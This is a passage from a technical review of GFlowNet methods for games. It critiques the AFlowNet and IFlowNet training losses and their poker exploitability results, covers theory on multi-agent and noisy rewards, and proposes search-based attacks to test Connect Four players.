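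An EFlowNet could learn a wrong model of its opponent in two ways. It may train against a fixed opponent, which Jiralerspong and colleagues find does not produce a robust player, especially when the opponent is weak. Or it may train by self-play that rarely reaches some positions, leaving it with a poor estimate of how the opponent would reply there, and an attacker would look for those positions.

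The last row of the table shows that the training loss also matters. The trajectory loss compares logarithms, so when no exact solution exists it averages the log-rewards, much as a logit rule does. The gamble is therefore mainly a risk for players trained on the step-by-step conditions, which average the rewards themselves. In the tic-tac-toe tournament for players trained that way, the player with $\lambda=15$ averaged 15 of 50 points when it moved first against the player with $\lambda=2$, while perfect play would have earned at least 25. Jiralerspong and colleagues suggest that a high $\lambda$ may encourage "overly-risky behaviour". The calculation supports that explanation, but they did not examine individual games to check whether gambles caused the losses.

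### IFlowNets and hidden information

AFlowNets assume that both players see the whole position. In *IFlowNets*, Artman, Di and Perkins (2026) extend AFlowNets to games with hidden information, where a player must choose one policy for all the histories it cannot tell apart. They first tried averaging the flows of those histories, as an EFlowNet averages over chance, but proved that flow in then no longer equals flow out. Their method instead adds the flows, and it reduces to the AFlowNet conditions when nothing is hidden.

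For training they use the AFlowNet trajectory loss, with exponentiated payoffs as rewards, and argue that the new conditions make it valid. But in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, no pair of policies brings this loss to zero. Zero loss would require the logarithm of $P_1(\text{rock})/P_1(\text{paper})$ to equal rock's payoff minus paper's, whatever the opponent played, and that difference is −1 against rock and 2 against scissors. Training therefore settles on a compromise that depends on the games it samples. One of the main attractions of AFlowNets, that their solution does not depend on how training explores, is lost.

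Artman and colleagues tested the method in three games. The first was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins and losses count double if either player chooses scissors. They report that the players found its equilibrium, which is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. The other two were Kuhn poker, which has three cards, and Leduc poker. In the poker games, they compared IFlowNets with NFSP and two forms of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Outcome-sampling Monte Carlo CFR (MCCFR) learns from one sampled line of play at a time, and deep CFR replaces the table of regrets with a neural network. Each method ran for 10,000 of its own iterations.

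| Method | Kuhn: exploitability | Kuhn: iterations per second | Leduc: exploitability | Leduc: iterations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFlowNet | 0.087 | 340 | 1.287 | 55 |
| Outcome-sampling MCCFR | 0.068 | 1,211 | 2.725 | 7.62 |
| NFSP | 0.417 | 0.35 | 2.691 | 0.09 |
| Deep CFR | 0.451 | 0.008 | 1.431 | 0.01 |

These are the only published exploitability figures for GFlowNet players that a limited search found, and they are less impressive than the ranking suggests. In Kuhn poker, a player who acts at random has an exploitability of 0.458 (half of NashConv), so NFSP and deep CFR had learned almost nothing. In Leduc poker, all four methods did worse than a player who always folds, whose exploitability Timbers and colleagues put at 1.00, if both papers use the same units. The comparison therefore shows how fast the methods begin to learn rather than how exploitable they are once trained.

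An iteration means something different for each method, so equal numbers of iterations don't mean equal amounts of data or compute. At the reported speeds, 10,000 iterations in Kuhn poker take about half a minute with an IFlowNet and two weeks with deep CFR. Simple MCCFR was faster than the IFlowNet in Kuhn and less exploitable. Artman and colleagues tested a range of settings and kept the least exploitable result. They report one figure per method and no spread between runs, so part of the differences may be due to luck.

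They also claim that IFlowNets reach a quantal response equilibrium, but only sketch the argument and leave a proper study to future work. They suggest that a designer could obtain many different equilibria of this kind by choosing the reward function. The claim is hard to reconcile with their result in rock-paper-scissors. If training samples games from the current policies and uses unscaled payoffs, minimising the trajectory loss should lead to the logit equilibrium with temperature 1. In the weighted game, that equilibrium plays about 43% rock, 31% paper and 27% scissors, with an exploitability of 0.23. Reaching the Nash equilibrium would require larger payoffs or a different way of sampling games, such as drawing on the store of older games used in training.

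### Theory for several agents and for noisy rewards

Brunswic, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Multi-Agent Generative Flow Networks*, study agents that build an object together and share a reward. Training one network for all the agents becomes computationally demanding, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. They instead multiply the agents' separate flows to get a joint flow, and prove that training it can make the team sample in proportion to the shared reward. The exact result requires a reward that splits into one factor per agent. Brunswic and colleagues state that the theory does not apply to non-cooperative agents, so it offers no guarantee against an opponent.

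Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, proves that GFlowNets tolerate some noise in their rewards. If each reward $R(x)$ changes by a random error $\varepsilon(x)$, the expected increase in the trajectory loss is at most

$$\frac{Z^2}{R_{\min}^4}\,\mathbb E[\varepsilon^2]$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the smallest reward. A second theorem bounds how far the noise shifts the distribution of finished objects, and that bound also grows as $R_{\min}$ shrinks. Yu therefore recommends adding a small constant to all rewards. The game rewards go the other way. A loss earns $e^{-\lambda}$, so at $\lambda=10$ the factor $1/R_{\min}^4$ is at least $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$, and the branching correction makes it larger still.

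Even a tight bound of this type would not limit exploitability. The second theorem assumes that errors in the rewards are independent and average zero. An opponent changes which results occur, rather than the rewards for winning and losing, and chooses its moves to do as much damage as possible.

### Testing a GFlowNet player with an attacker

The same limited search found no study that trains an attacker against a GFlowNet player. Neither the AFlowNet nor the IFlowNet paper does so. Such an attacker is less necessary for IFlowNets in Kuhn and Leduc poker, where exploitability can be measured exactly.

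An attack on the Connect Four players would take fairly little compute. They don't search and always play their most probable move, so once the network is frozen, a program searching for a refutation only has to consider the attacker's moves. The perfect solver that Jiralerspong and colleagues used can check at each step whether the AFlowNet's last move gave up a win or a draw. The search-based attacker of Timbers and colleagues already plays Connect Four and could look for refutations that an exhaustive search doesn't have time to reach. Running these attacks on players with different values of $\lambda$, trained on each of the two losses, would also test whether the gambling problem occurs in practice.

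Jiralerspong and colleagues hope to scale AFlowNets to Go and chess, which would be a harder test. They expect to need better algorithms, because the trajectory loss becomes noisy and uses a lot of memory in long games.
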